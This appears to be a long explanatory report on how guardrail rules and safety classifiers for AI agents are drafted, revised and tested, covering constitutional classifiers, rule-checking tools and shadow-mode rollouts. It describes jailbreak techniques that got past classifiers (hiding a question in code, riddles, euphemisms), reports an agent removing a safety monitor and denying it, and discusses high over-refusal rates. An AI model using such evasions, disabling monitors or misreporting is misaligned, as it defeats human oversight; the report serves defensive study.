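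Waiting is riskier for a coding agent's guardrail than for a spam filter, because a single leaked key can be so expensive. There is also much less evidence, since a company may have only one leak to learn from. Spammers send nearly the same text to thousands of people, so Mason could require a phrase to appear in at least 34 messages before it became a rule. The company could still use points as SpamAssassin does. A rule drafted from one incident would add to an action's risk score, and the action would go to a person only if there were other signs of danger.

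## What do constitutions written for AI models show about drafting and revising rules?

A SpamAssassin rule matches the same messages every time it runs, but the effect of a principle such as "do not help anyone make a chemical weapon" can vary because a language model has to learn or interpret it. AI companies have published several constitutions, which are written sets of principles for training or judging an AI model. They have also published how often some of the resulting safeguards refused ordinary requests, which gives some evidence of how far careful wording controls what a rule does.

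### Three ways a sentence can act

Suppose a company's policy forbids sending confidential data to outsiders, and the company wants to add "except to the payroll provider". How much work this takes depends on how the policy reaches the model that applies it.

If a judging model reads the policy before each decision, as gpt-oss-safeguard does, an edit to the file makes the exception apply from the next decision. If the policy is used to generate training data for a classifier (a model that labels requests or answers as harmful or harmless), a language model first has to write examples of permitted payroll transfers. Engineers then retrain the classifier, reset the score at which it blocks, and test it again.

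Developers can also use the text to train the main model. Azar's *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses its constitution to create training examples and to rank the model's responses. An edit then reaches users only with a later version of the model. OpenAI's Model Spec is the company's public account of how its models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as a target usually zero to three months ahead of current behavior.

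| Where the sentence acts | What an edit requires | When the edit takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Text that a judging model reads | Saving the new text | At the next decision |
| Specification for a classifier's training data | New examples, retraining, a new threshold | When the retrained classifier goes live |
| Guidance for training the main model | New training data, training and evaluation | With a later model release |

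*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) compared trained classifiers with three versions of a prompted judging model. The trained classifiers were cheaper to run and added fewer refusals of ordinary requests. Some of the saving came from the choice of model, since the prompted versions ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the trained ones on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### From two lists to a classifier

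Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that get past a model's safeguards on most questions in a subject. Their published constitution for chemical weapons has a harmless list and a harmful list, which covers acquiring, producing, formulating and delivering certain controlled chemicals.

The harmless list is much longer and includes school laboratory procedures, the chemistry of cooking, and wastewater treatment. It also includes phishing scams and counterfeit money, under a heading for harmful topics outside chemistry, because this classifier is supposed to react only to chemical weapons. Anyone who copied the list into a general-purpose guardrail without knowing its scope would permit fraud.

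The harmless list includes "Purification of natural gas" and "Developing release systems for a computer program", which look odd until one compares them with the harmful entries about purifying chemicals and releasing them. The developers appear to have included these harmless entries to stop the classifier from treating the shared words as signs of danger. An incident report leaves out such similar but harmless cases, but here the developers supplied them in advance.

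A language model that has not been trained to refuse then writes requests for each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes accidental refusals. Software multiplies the examples by translating, paraphrasing and disguising them, and another program invents new attacks. Sharma and colleagues also add harmless requests and answers collected from contractors. They train two classifiers on all this data, one that reads the user's request and another that reads the answer as the model produces it and can stop it partway.

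Sharma and colleagues recommend checking that the harmless requests from the attack-writing program do not come too close to the boundary with harmful ones, where labels become unreliable. This limits the value of near neighbors, because training on mislabeled examples reinforces the wrong distinction.

### From 44% to a fraction of a percent

The first version refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Nearly all of those refusals must have been false alarms, since few people ask a chatbot about weapons of mass destruction. Sharma and colleagues had deliberately favored security over convenience. No outside tester found a universal jailbreak in an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attempts.

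For the next version, the developers greatly expanded the harmless list, reset the thresholds and added more ways of varying the training examples. With the constitution from the first version, the new classifiers refused about 1.74% of traffic and also let fewer of the recorded attacks through. A more lenient threshold alone would have let more through, so the classifiers must have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. But the testers had designed those attacks against the first version, and new attacks might have succeeded more often.

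With the narrower constitution for chemical weapons, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 more refusals. The increase was more noticeable among questions about chemistry. An average over all users doesn't show this, because most users never ask about chemistry.

Sharma and colleagues made their three changes together, so we can't tell how much the longer harmless list contributed to the fall from 44% to 1.74%. However, they report that classifiers trained without a harmless list are worse at stopping attacks. This happens because developers set a limit on false alarms, and a classifier that confuses school chemistry with weapons can stay under that limit only by flagging less of everything.

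### A repair that left the rules alone

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers later got past this design. Some scattered a forbidden question through a long piece of computer code and had the model reassemble it. Others had the model answer in riddles or call dangerous ingredients "food flavorings". The first classifier checked the request and the second checked the answer, but each looked harmless on its own. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues responded by having one classifier check the answer together with the request.

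This classifier was better but needed more compute, so the researchers put one that needed less in front of it to select suspicious exchanges. In the final system, the first check is a probe, a simple formula applied to the internal activity of the model it protects. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier.

| System | Serious weaknesses found | Attack attempts | Running cost (old design = 100) | Production traffic refused |
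|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old design | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system's refusal rate of 0.050% is more fairly compared with the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues' own table gives for the old design. They compare it instead with the 0.38% from 2025, which came from a different constitution and an earlier sample of traffic. Two of the intermediate systems refused even less than the final one. The large and certain gain is the lower cost. The final system's apparent lead in security over the two-stage system could easily be chance, since testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, and the two-stage system's rate would have produced about 1.7.

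The 0.05% figure, or 500 refusals per million requests, comes from a month in shadow mode on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting on December 1, 2025. Some of those refusals may have been of real attacks, so the false alarm rate could be lower.

None of these improvements required rewording the constitution. The old classifiers had failed because they could not evaluate the request and the answer together. A program that can only edit rules might have responded to the same attacks by banning riddles, or questions about code with many small functions. Whoever drafts a rule from an incident should first check whether an existing rule already forbade what happened and the monitor lacked the information to apply it.

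### Principles inferred from people's choices

People chose the categories in these constitutions. Software can also work backwards from decisions to principles, as in *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024). The data are pairs of answers, with a record of which answer in each pair somebody preferred. The goal is a set of at most n principles that lets a language model reproduce as many of those choices as possible. In symbols, the method looks for

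c* = argmax, over constitutions c with |c| ≤ n, of agreement(p_o, p_M(c)),

where p_o stands for the original choices, p_M(c) for the choices of model M when it follows constitution c, and agreement for the percentage of pairs on which the two are identical.

A language model first proposes principles, and a second model groups similar ones. The software then keeps one from each group, tests these on the data and discards those that do badly.

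The definition allows more than one best solution. Suppose people compare 100 pairs of answers from a coding assistant. In 90 pairs, one answer is longer and also contains a security warning, and people prefer it 81 times. In the other ten, the shorter answer has the warning, and people choose each answer five times. "Prefer the answer with a security warning" agrees with 86 of the 100 choices, and so does "prefer the longer answer". A model trained on the first principle would warn people about risks, while a model trained on the second would pad its answers. Telling the two principles apart would require more pairs in which the shorter answer has the warning.

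Chance also affects the result, because a language model may propose different candidates on a second run and the software picks one principle from each group at random. A principle that forbids sharing salary data could land in the same group as one that permits sharing it with the payroll office, and only one of them would be kept. The result also depends on M, since another model may interpret the same words differently and reproduce fewer of the choices. A company using inferred principles as rules should at least repeat the process several times and have more than one model apply the results. If the versions disagree about real cases, a high agreement score on the original data is no reason to prefer one of them.

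The people who supplied the choices approved particular answers, but no step in the procedure has anyone approve the principles. This matters little for the use that *Inverse Constitutional AI* proposes, which is to reveal what those people valued, including their biases. If they favored long answers, "prefer the longer answer" correctly describes their behavior, though it would be a bad rule to enforce.

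HARD and SafeCoEvo revise their written guidance from failures instead of preferences, usually with far fewer cases, so even more principles will fit the evidence equally well. The choice among them can matter a great deal. In the HARD experiment with a poisoned memory, one model's rules helped the agent do its legitimate work, while another's almost stopped that work. Because HARD rewrites its whole policy every round, a person's approval of one version is weak evidence that the next is acceptable.

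### Two public rulebooks

The Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are the work of people at large companies with time to deliberate, yet their revision histories differ considerably.

OpenAI has published the Model Spec since 2024 and gives versions their own dated web addresses, so anyone can compare them. The *Model Spec* (2025) opens with three company goals, including protection from legal and reputational harm. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the version of October 29, 2026 is built around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. By the time OpenAI announced an earlier version in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, it had begun testing models against each principle. OpenAI also placed the text in the public domain, put its source on GitHub, and asked around 1,000 people to review model behavior and proposed rules.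 Some of their comments led to changes, though OpenAI acknowledges that the group did not represent broad opinion.

Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, and dozens of people have written parts of it. The usual reasons for a change are public complaints, problems found in testing, new safety policies and new products. OpenAI describes the people who approve the final text only as a broad group from different departments. Outsiders can therefore see what changed and when, but not who accepted responsibility for it.

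Official summaries can leave out details that matter. The note for October 29, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), mentions revised guidance on side effects, the unintended consequences of an agent's actions. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new texts and quotes a more specific change log entry, which moves the principle on controlling side effects from root level, which nobody outside OpenAI can override, to user level, where users can. The note doesn't mention this move, so someone who read only the note would not know to ask whether it mattered. Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, judged that it made no practical difference because of what users could already do.

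Mowshowitz also objects that the update removed sections such as "Love humanity" under the label of retiring style guidance, and that many of the new examples have obvious answers. OpenAI says it aims to choose examples near a difficult boundary. An easy example can confirm that a model has the general idea, but it doesn't help with cases that people and models are likely to get wrong.

Some rules become unnecessary as models improve. In August 2026, OpenAI deleted guidance written for models that did not yet reason step by step before answering. The company had earlier explained that one section told models to show their work on hard calculations, which newer models learn to do without being told. Developers can confidently delete such a rule only if they know which weakness it was meant to correct.

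Anthropic made a more drastic revision when it replaced its original constitution, published in May 2023, partly because Claude struggled to apply its instructions to new situations (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude*, 2026). *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) describes the change as a move away from training the model on a simple list. The new document keeps a few firm prohibitions, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons, but relies mainly on explaining its values. It is 84 pages long and its main intended reader is Claude itself (Mor, Abend and colleagues, *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*), whereas OpenAI writes the Model Spec mainly for people.

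Completely rewriting a constitution makes it hard to trace a change in behavior to a change in the text, because few old sentences have counterparts in the new version. Long explanations may help a model with unfamiliar cases, but they also make reviewers more likely to disagree about whether an answer complied.

Anthropic is more open about authorship. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists five people and "several Claude models" as authors, identifies the two lead authors and thanks external reviewers. Models therefore helped write the principles that shape later models, much as the agent in AIR writes the rule that will bind it, although here named people took responsibility for the result. The byline does not identify the models, so anyone who later discovers a bias in a particular Claude model cannot use it to check whether that model contributed.

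Both companies invite criticism. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI asked members of the public where they disagree with the balance in the new version. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, say there is still little independent advice on how to write such documents. They offer some and list eight open problems.

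### Clear words, uncertain effects

OpenAI admits that its models do not fully follow the Model Spec and gives several reasons. Training may lag behind the text or accidentally teach something that contradicts it, and no set of examples covers every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. For example, a model that has practiced asking permission before deleting files may have learned to ask only when a command contains the word "delete". It would then remove a folder through a Python function without asking, even though the principle is clear to a human reader.

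Some departures are more serious. Constantin reports that, a week before the October update, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. Honesty and transparency are among the five values in the new text, but listing them is no evidence that the next agent will behave differently.

OpenAI publishes a set of test scenarios that covers as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible, with a few examples for each. Newer models score better on these tests. OpenAI attributes a small part of the improvement to testing older models against rules written after their training, so a compliance score means little unless it is reported with the versions of both the model and the Model Spec.

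Two classifiers based on the same constitution can treat people differently. Cunningham and colleagues trained a probe and a separate classifier on largely the same examples and set both to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats, but the probe refused harmless scientific requests more often. Programming errors can also make a system depart from its constitution. While outside testers were attacking the first version of Sharma and colleagues' system, a fault let them receive up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) after the classifier had flagged an answer.

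An edit can also affect unrelated subjects because of how developers set thresholds. Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks while keeping false alarms under fixed limits. Suppose the limit is ten false alarms per 1,000 harmless requests, and six of the ten concern water treatment. Someone adds water treatment to the harmless list, and after retraining those six disappear. Six more false alarms are now allowed, so the same procedure selects a stricter threshold, which catches more attacks but also blocks six harmless questions about garden pesticides. Gardeners would have no way of guessing that these refusals resulted from an edit that only added a permission.

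## Which checks can software run before a rule takes effect?

Before a rule is released, software can run the old and new versions on the same requests and list the decisions that differ, which can reveal side effects like the blocked pesticide questions. It can also check whether the new rule contradicts an old one, whether it causes errors in cases that were previously handled correctly, and whether its code is safe to run. VEPA, a guardrail by Nguyen and colleagues that stores its rules as logical conditions, runs several such checks in sequence.

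### Finding two rules that disagree

VEPA records each agent action in eight fields: actor, action, data, recipient, purpose, authorization, context and tool. The values come from fixed lists. A small language model fills in any field the logs do not supply directly, and writes "unknown" where it finds no evidence. Each condition in a rule tests whether a field's value is, or is not, in a given set. The rule applies when all its conditions are true.

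When feedback reveals mistakes, a larger model proposes adding, deleting or rewriting rules, splitting a broad rule, or merging redundant ones. A conventional program then checks that no two rules with opposite decisions could apply to the same event. It can do this without past cases, because two rules overlap whenever they share at least one permitted value for every field.

Suppose a company has rule A, "refuse if the data is confidential and the recipient is external". The rule blocks the monthly transfer of salary data to the payroll provider. After somebody complains, the model proposes rule B, "allow if the purpose is payroll and the action is approved".

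| Field | Rule A (refuse) | Rule B (allow) | Values in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Confidential | Any | Confidential |
| Recipient | External | Any | External |
| Purpose | Any | Payroll | Payroll |
| Authorization | Any | Approved | Approved |

The two rules share a value in every row, so they conflict. The last column describes an event that both rules apply to, an approved payroll transfer of confidential data to an outsider. The program rejects the proposal and sends this event back to the model as proof of the conflict.

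The model can repair the conflict by splitting rule A in two:

- A1: refuse if the data is confidential, the recipient is external and the purpose is not payroll.
- A2: refuse if the data is confidential, the recipient is external, the purpose is payroll and the action is not approved.

Rule B now shares no purpose with A1 and no authorization value with A2, so the new set passes and the salary transfer goes through.

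Passing does not make B a good rule, because B does not restrict who the recipient can be. It would also allow an agent to send everyone's salary to a stranger if the record showed an approved payroll purpose, which Rule A blocked. An exception for the payroll provider alone would be safer, but VEPA can make one only if its fixed lists include a value that identifies the provider.

Missing information can also cause errors, because "unknown" counts as an ordinary value and "not approved" is therefore true of a transfer whose approval status is unknown. In A2 this is the cautious result, since the rule refuses the transfer. But a rule that allows sharing any data "not marked confidential" would let through data whose sensitivity nobody had established. Nguyen and colleagues instruct the model not to let missing information satisfy a negative condition by accident. If the model followed that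 instruction in A2, no rule would refuse a payroll transfer with unknown approval.

### Weighing repairs against regressions

VEPA replays past events under each proposed rule set that passes the conflict test. It calculates one macro-F1 score on the cases that the old rules got wrong or did not cover, and another on the cases they got right. After trying up to 30 proposals, it picks the one for which the lower of its two scores is highest. The scores below are invented.

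| Proposal | Score on past failures | Score on past successes | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

VEPA would choose the second proposal, although the first breaks nothing. It allows some regressions in exchange for repairs. In a test that mixed three benchmarks, VEPA's updates made 3.8% of previously correct decisions wrong, compared with 8.5% for LiSA, the guardrail that learns from users' reports, and 12.7% for RIPPER, a rule-learning program from the 1990s.

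An average like this weights all regressions equally, but a company may care far more about some than others. The company could list a few cases that no update may break, such as the payroll run and every confirmed leak, and have the software reject any proposal that fails one of them.

### When does a rule have enough support?

After a rule passes these checks, VEPA estimates its error rate using the same kind of Beta distribution as LiSA. The rule becomes active only once the median estimate is at most 5%. That takes 13 supporting events if none contradict the rule, about 32 if one does, and about 51 if two do.

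VEPA counts only events that the rule applies to, which is stricter than LiSA's evidence threshold. If the model changes a rule, the software recounts using the new conditions.

The median is a lenient standard. After 13 supporting events and no contradictions, there is still a 49% chance that the true error rate is above 5%, and a 5% chance that it is above 19%. It would take 58 supporting events with no contradictions to be 95% sure that the rate is below 5%. Nguyen and colleagues chose the median so that VEPA could build up rules quickly from sparse feedback. They suggest that operators set a stricter limit for rules that allow actions if wrongly allowing something is the worse mistake.

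As with LiSA, a rule's support includes the failures that the model wrote it to fix. Eight bad transfers and five older events that fit the new rule would be enough to activate it. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that counting those failures makes the estimates optimistic. They suggest, among other remedies, judging the rule on past evidence that the model has not seen.

### How well VEPA worked

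By the end of the tests, VEPA's active rules covered about 80% of new events on an agent safety benchmark, 89% on an agent security benchmark and 88% on a risky tool use benchmark. On the events it covered, its macro-F1 was 0.81 for safety, 0.02 above the best alternative, and 0.76 for tool use, 0.09 above the best alternative. On a mixture of all three benchmarks, it scored 0.86, compared with 0.80 for LiSA and 0.78 for AGrail, the checklist guardrail.

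These scores suggest that the error estimates are much too low. Every active rule had an estimated error rate of at most 5%. But about half the cases in these benchmarks are harmful, so a macro-F1 between 0.76 and 0.86 means roughly 14% to 24% of the decisions were wrong. Reusing the same evidence to write and judge a rule probably explains much of the gap.

When Nguyen and colleagues reversed 10% of the labels at random, VEPA still scored higher (0.81) than AGrail (0.77) and LiSA (0.76).

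They also removed parts of VEPA one at a time and scored each version on all events, counting an event that no rule covered as a mistake. Macro-F1 fell by 0.13 without the program that checks the rules and by 0.03 without the evidence threshold. The second drop matters more than its size suggests, because removing the threshold lets more rules apply sooner, which should leave fewer events uncovered. The extra rules must have led to enough wrong decisions to outweigh that advantage.

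VEPA's guarantees do not cover mistakes in the record. If the small language model records an outside recipient as internal, neither A1 nor A2 applies. The same mistake can mislead the model that writes the rules. After a leak to an outsider wrongly recorded as internal, that model might propose a rule against sharing confidential data with colleagues. The conflict test would pass this rule unless an existing rule allowed such sharing.

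### Rules with security holes of their own

A rule written as program code may itself be unsafe. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes EVOLVE, in which a language model writes short Python functions. Each function reads the user's request and the agent's planned action, and reports whether it found a danger. If the library already holds a similar function, the model merges the two.

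The model then audits each function for ten common weaknesses, such as letting an attacker's text run as a command or storing private information unencrypted. It has up to three rounds to repair the problems it finds, and EVOLVE discards functions that still fail.

Before the audit, over 20% of the functions written by DeepSeek and GPT-4o, averaged across tasks, had at least one of these weaknesses, although the models had been instructed to avoid them. The audit cut the share from 44.78% to 8.20% for DeepSeek's functions on programming tasks and from 15.89% to 1.87% for GPT-4o's functions on finance tasks.

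These percentages are based on a language model's judgments, so Yang and colleagues also asked four security researchers to inspect samples without seeing the model's verdicts. The table gives their combined counts for three benchmarks.

| | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Functions inspected | 360 | 360 |
| Flawed according to the researchers | 86 | 26 |
| Flawed according to the model | 89 | 25 |
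| Flawed functions that the model missed | 12 | 6 |

The researchers confirm that the problem exists and that the repairs remove most of it. The model missed 14% of the flawed functions before repair and 23% afterwards. These numbers are small, but an increase is to be expected because the model can repair only the flaws it notices.

The model also reports flaws that don't exist. In one published example, it reported that a function for checking emails could write sensitive information to a log and contained a faulty text pattern. The function as printed writes no log, and the pattern works correctly in Python.

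None of this measures whether the functions block too much, so code could pass an audit for all ten weaknesses and still interrupt a coding agent's routine work. For example, one published function, meant to stop attackers from running commands, reports a risk if a user asks the agent to check a log file and the agent opens it with "cat", the standard command for displaying a file.

Yang and colleagues tested a finished library of functions. Their percentages imply that GPT-4o flagged 91 of 97 harmless cases on its own and 53 with the library, which is still more than half. The complete system, which can write new functions during the test, did much better, with a precision of 0.93 on the full benchmark.

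### Trying a rule without enforcing it

*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes PayPal's use of shadow mode in the gateway that connects more than 12,000 of its developers to AI models. The gateway is built on Envoy, an open-source network proxy, and has a separate switch that turns on blocking. PayPal's controls are spending limits and access rules written by people, so its experience is evidence about releasing rules safely, but not about the quality of machine-written rules.

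Administrators at PayPal can also test a draft spending limit against what people have already spent that day, week or month. A new limit counts earlier spending, so it could block someone the moment it is switched on. When PayPal replaced the program that evaluates its rules, engineers ran the old and new programs side by side and checked that their decisions were identical. Sasidharan and colleagues strongly recommend shadow mode but do not report how many bad rules it caught.

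A log of what a rule would have blocked is more useful when software compares it with the decisions of the rules already in force. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) proposes replaying saved cases under a new rule set and listing those it would newly allow, deny or send to a person. The edited text is a poor guide to these effects because changing one word may alter thousands of decisions or none.

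Suppose an engineer wants to replace the rule "block network calls" with a narrower one that covers scripts that read a credential and contact an outside host. Software can replay 10,000 logged actions under both rules.

| Old rule | New rule | Actions | What a reviewer finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Allow | 270 | 268 package installations, 2 uploads of customer data |
| Allow | Refuse | 10 | 9 scripts logging in to a supplier's website, 1 leaked key |
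| Refuse | Refuse | 30 | No change |
| Allow | Allow | 9,690 | No change |

The new rule would cut refusals from 300 to 40, but the list shows that it would also release customer data twice and break nine routine logins. The reviewer can find these problems by reading only the 280 listed actions, starting with the newly allowed ones, where a mistake may be hardest to undo.

Shadow mode can't show how an agent would respond to a refusal, because the rule doesn't actually block anything. A blocked agent may give up, ask the user, or look for another way to do the same thing. The log therefore shows fairly well which action the rule would stop first in a session, but not what would happen next.

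A rule in shadow mode also provides no protection. After a serious leak, an operator could immediately enforce a very narrow rule, such as blocking the server that received the key, and run the broader draft in shadow mode.

### How many harmless cases are enough?

The need for about 3,000 harmless cases to show a false-positive rate below 0.1% follows from a short calculation. If a rule's true false-positive rate is f, the chance that it raises no false alarm in n independent harmless cases is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the test cannot rule out at 95% confidence:

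f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

| Harmless cases tested, no false alarms | Highest plausible false-positive rate | Wrong blocks per million harmless actions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 100 |

A single false alarm among 3,000 cases raises the limit to about 0.16%. The operator would then need around 4,750 cases in total, with no further false alarms, to bring it back to 0.1%.

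Such large tests are often practical. VEPA takes about a quarter of a millisecond to check a rule against an event, so replaying a million finished records would take about four minutes. A person needs to review only the records the rule would block, rather than label them all in advance. Rules that a language model has to interpret take much more computation to test, since each case requires another call to the model.

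The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and resemble future work. Three thousand runs of the same nightly build are closer to one case than to 3,000. It also assumes that the operator tests only one rule. Suppose a model drafts 30 unrelated rules, each with a true false-positive rate of 0.1%. Each rule has only a 5% chance of passing 3,000 cases without a false alarm, but the chance that at least one will pass is about 78%. An operator who keeps whichever draft passes should test it again on fresh cases.

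The same formula applies to misses. A rule that catches all ten known leaks could still miss up to 26% of future leaks, even if they resemble the known ones.

VEPA's 5% limit is a different kind of rate because it applies only to events that a rule covers. If a refusal rule covers 1% of all actions and is wrong about 5% of those, it wrongly blocks 500 actions per million. Twenty such rules covering different actions would wrongly block 10,000 per million.

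### Checkers that share the writer's mistakes

A second language model can review a draft rule in seconds, but it may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote it. If neither has information showing that a company's build script downloads packages, both will approve the rule "block network calls".

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show how much depends on whether two models make the same mistakes. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, they both accept a false claim at the rate

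p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models are wrong about 10% and 5% of false claims, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about 0.5% of false claims. That rises to 5% if the first model also makes every error the second one makes.

A common remedy is to choose a checker from a different developer. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs drawn from 15 openly available models on simple factual claims, reading each model's judgment from its internal activity. The average correlation between errors was 0.26 for pairs from different model families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another way of reading the judgments, it was higher, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. In the example above, the same drop in correlation would reduce shared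 errors from 2.9% to 2.2%. Choosing the most accurate checker available is probably better than choosing one because it comes from a different developer.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, found a larger benefit in a task closer to reviewing rules. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces written by an AI model (code, tutorials and presentation scripts). Two reviews by that model, in fresh sessions, found 42.7% of the errors on average. One review by that model and one by GPT-5.4, from another developer, found 56.7%. However, this was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from adding a better reviewer rather than from using two different models. A cheaper model from a third developer reviewed no better than the original model.

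*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) found that a fixed checker misses a larger share of a model's errors as the model improves, because the remaining errors are subtler. After upgrading the model that writes its rules, a company should therefore measure again how many planted mistakes the checker finds.

Asking a checker about opposite claims can expose some of its errors without labels. If it agrees both that a rule will block package installations and that the rule will allow them, it must be wrong about one. Gorbett and colleagues use pairs of opposite claims to prove that two models share at least some errors. The method can't detect wrong answers that are consistent with each other.

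Conventional programs can share blind spots too, if people build the test from the same assumptions as the rules. The software by Mohsenzadegan and colleagues was 98.9% accurate on their own synthetic benchmark, whose correct answers followed the same ideas about evidence and review as the software. It was 80% accurate on 150 other cases judged by two people, who agreed on every case. All 30 errors were actions that it sent for review but both people would have allowed. Two other rule engines, given equivalent policies, also made 30 errors of this kind, so three programs could agree on a decision that both people thought was wrong.

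The best protection against a bad rule is evidence that came from neither the rule's writer nor its checker. For example, if the rule "block network calls" makes a real build fail in a test environment, that failure counts against the rule no matter how many models approved it.

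## What does human sign-off catch, and what does it miss?

A person who reviews a machine-written rule may know things that no log contains, such as that the company changed its payroll provider last week. How much this helps depends on what the person is asked to approve. Sangfor, a Chinese security company, retrains its guardrail when a new threat appears, using a system that Ming and colleagues call Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails (SESG). People mostly approve the incident and leave the rest to software. SESG has been Sangfor's main way of updating its guardrail since April 2026.

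### Two hours of human work

SESG deals with two kinds of failure. One is a familiar harmful request in an unfamiliar form, such as classical Chinese. The other is a harmful subject that the guardrail never learned about, such as help with gambling. Sangfor's security team collects new forms of attack from customers, its own test attacks, research papers and online forums. New subjects come mainly from customers' complaints. Software also looks for conversations unlike anything in the training data and passes them to the team once it has a group of at least 30 similar ones. The team decides whether they show a new harm, a harmless change in traffic, or noise.

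People first act at this point. If they confirm a threat, they prepare a description of it and at least 30 examples. In the description, they also distinguish harmful cases from harmless ones. For gambling, coaching someone to bet is harmful, but discouraging gambling or analyzing it for a regulator is not.

Language models then write harmful and harmless training examples and check them against the description. Other software selects the most useful ones, retrains the guardrail and tests it. People act again only if the new version fails twice.

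With SESG, the human work takes about two hours per threat, and a whole round takes 16 to 24 hours. The manual process it replaced took 40 to 90 hours of elapsed time, including training runs. Ming and colleagues compare that total with the two hours of human work alone, so the saving in human work is probably large but smaller than their comparison implies.

In its first two months, SESG closed 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data. The models that write SESG's examples are weak in such languages, so the security team took over.

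Ming and colleagues require human confirmation instead of letting the software start a round by itself, because confirmation keeps out bad examples and makes the system hard to poison. A mistake at this point would be serious, since SESG applies the team's description to every example. But they don't report how many proposed threats the team rejected, so it is unclear how many bad ones this check stops.

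### How old protections could slip away

Ming and colleagues mention in passing that new versions must clear a release review, but they don't list it among the points where people act. In their account, software decides whether a version passes, using two thresholds. The version needs an F1 of at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat, and its F1 on any earlier threat can be at most 5 points below the current version's. If its F1 on the new threat is under 90, SESG writes new examples. Any other version that fails gets a round of corrective training.

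The second threshold can miss a gradual decline because it compares each version only with the last one. Suppose F1 on an old threat starts at 99 and falls five points in each of five updates, to 74. All five updates pass, although the guardrail would now fail badly if the same threat were new. Sangfor could prevent this by setting a fixed minimum for each threat or comparing each version with the best earlier score.

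The published scores show no such slide. By the sixth update, SESG's score on each of the five earlier threats was at most 0.6 points lower than when it first learned that threat, and no single update had lowered any of these scores by more than 0.9 points. This is probably because each round retrains the original model on the examples kept from every earlier round. The thresholds don't cover general safety benchmarks, though. On one of these, a moderation test from OpenAI, F1 fell by 4 points when the guardrail learned about gambling, then recovered most of that loss in the next update.

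A guardrail can also have a high F1 and still block many harmless requests. Before the guardrail learned about role-play attacks, it blocked 67% of the harmless role-play requests in the test and still had an F1 of 84. Even a version with an F1 of 95 could block about a tenth of the harmless requests, if it caught every attack and the test had as many attacks as harmless requests. The version Sangfor released blocked only 1.7%, but the thresholds did not require a rate that low. Someone reading a sample of the blocked requests would notice the difference at once.

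### Rules that seem clear

Nobody at Sangfor can read the new rule, because it exists only in the model's weights. AutoSpec's rules are short logical conditions, so a person can review them directly. Ma and colleagues asked 10 practitioners, each with more than a year's experience of machine-learning systems, to compare these rules with a language model that classifies actions. For each of four cases, the practitioners saw the log, the correct verdict, and an explanation from each method, and gave scores from 1 to 5.

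| Question | AutoSpec's rules | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| How easy is the decision to understand? | 4.97 | 3.45 |
| How easy is the method to modify? | 4.83 | 2.73 |
| How far would you trust it in production? | 4.80 | 2.77 |

The practitioners preferred AutoSpec in 101 of 120 comparisons, and the other 19 were ties. They said that with AutoSpec they could see which condition had caused a decision and could suggest exact edits. They doubted that anyone could fix the language model by rewording its instructions, since a small change might unblock something else.

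These are good results for readability, and being able to edit a rule is useful when it goes wrong. But the study measured whether rules seemed clear and trustworthy, not whether reviewers could find bad ones, and the practitioners already knew the correct verdicts. A bad rule such as "Block network calls" is still clear, and might well have scored close to 5 on the first question.

People do much worse when they have to judge for themselves whether a readable rule is right. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, gave 62 people formal rules for a team of simulated agents playing capture the flag and asked them whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win. The participants were right 45% of the time. Half of the rule sets were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

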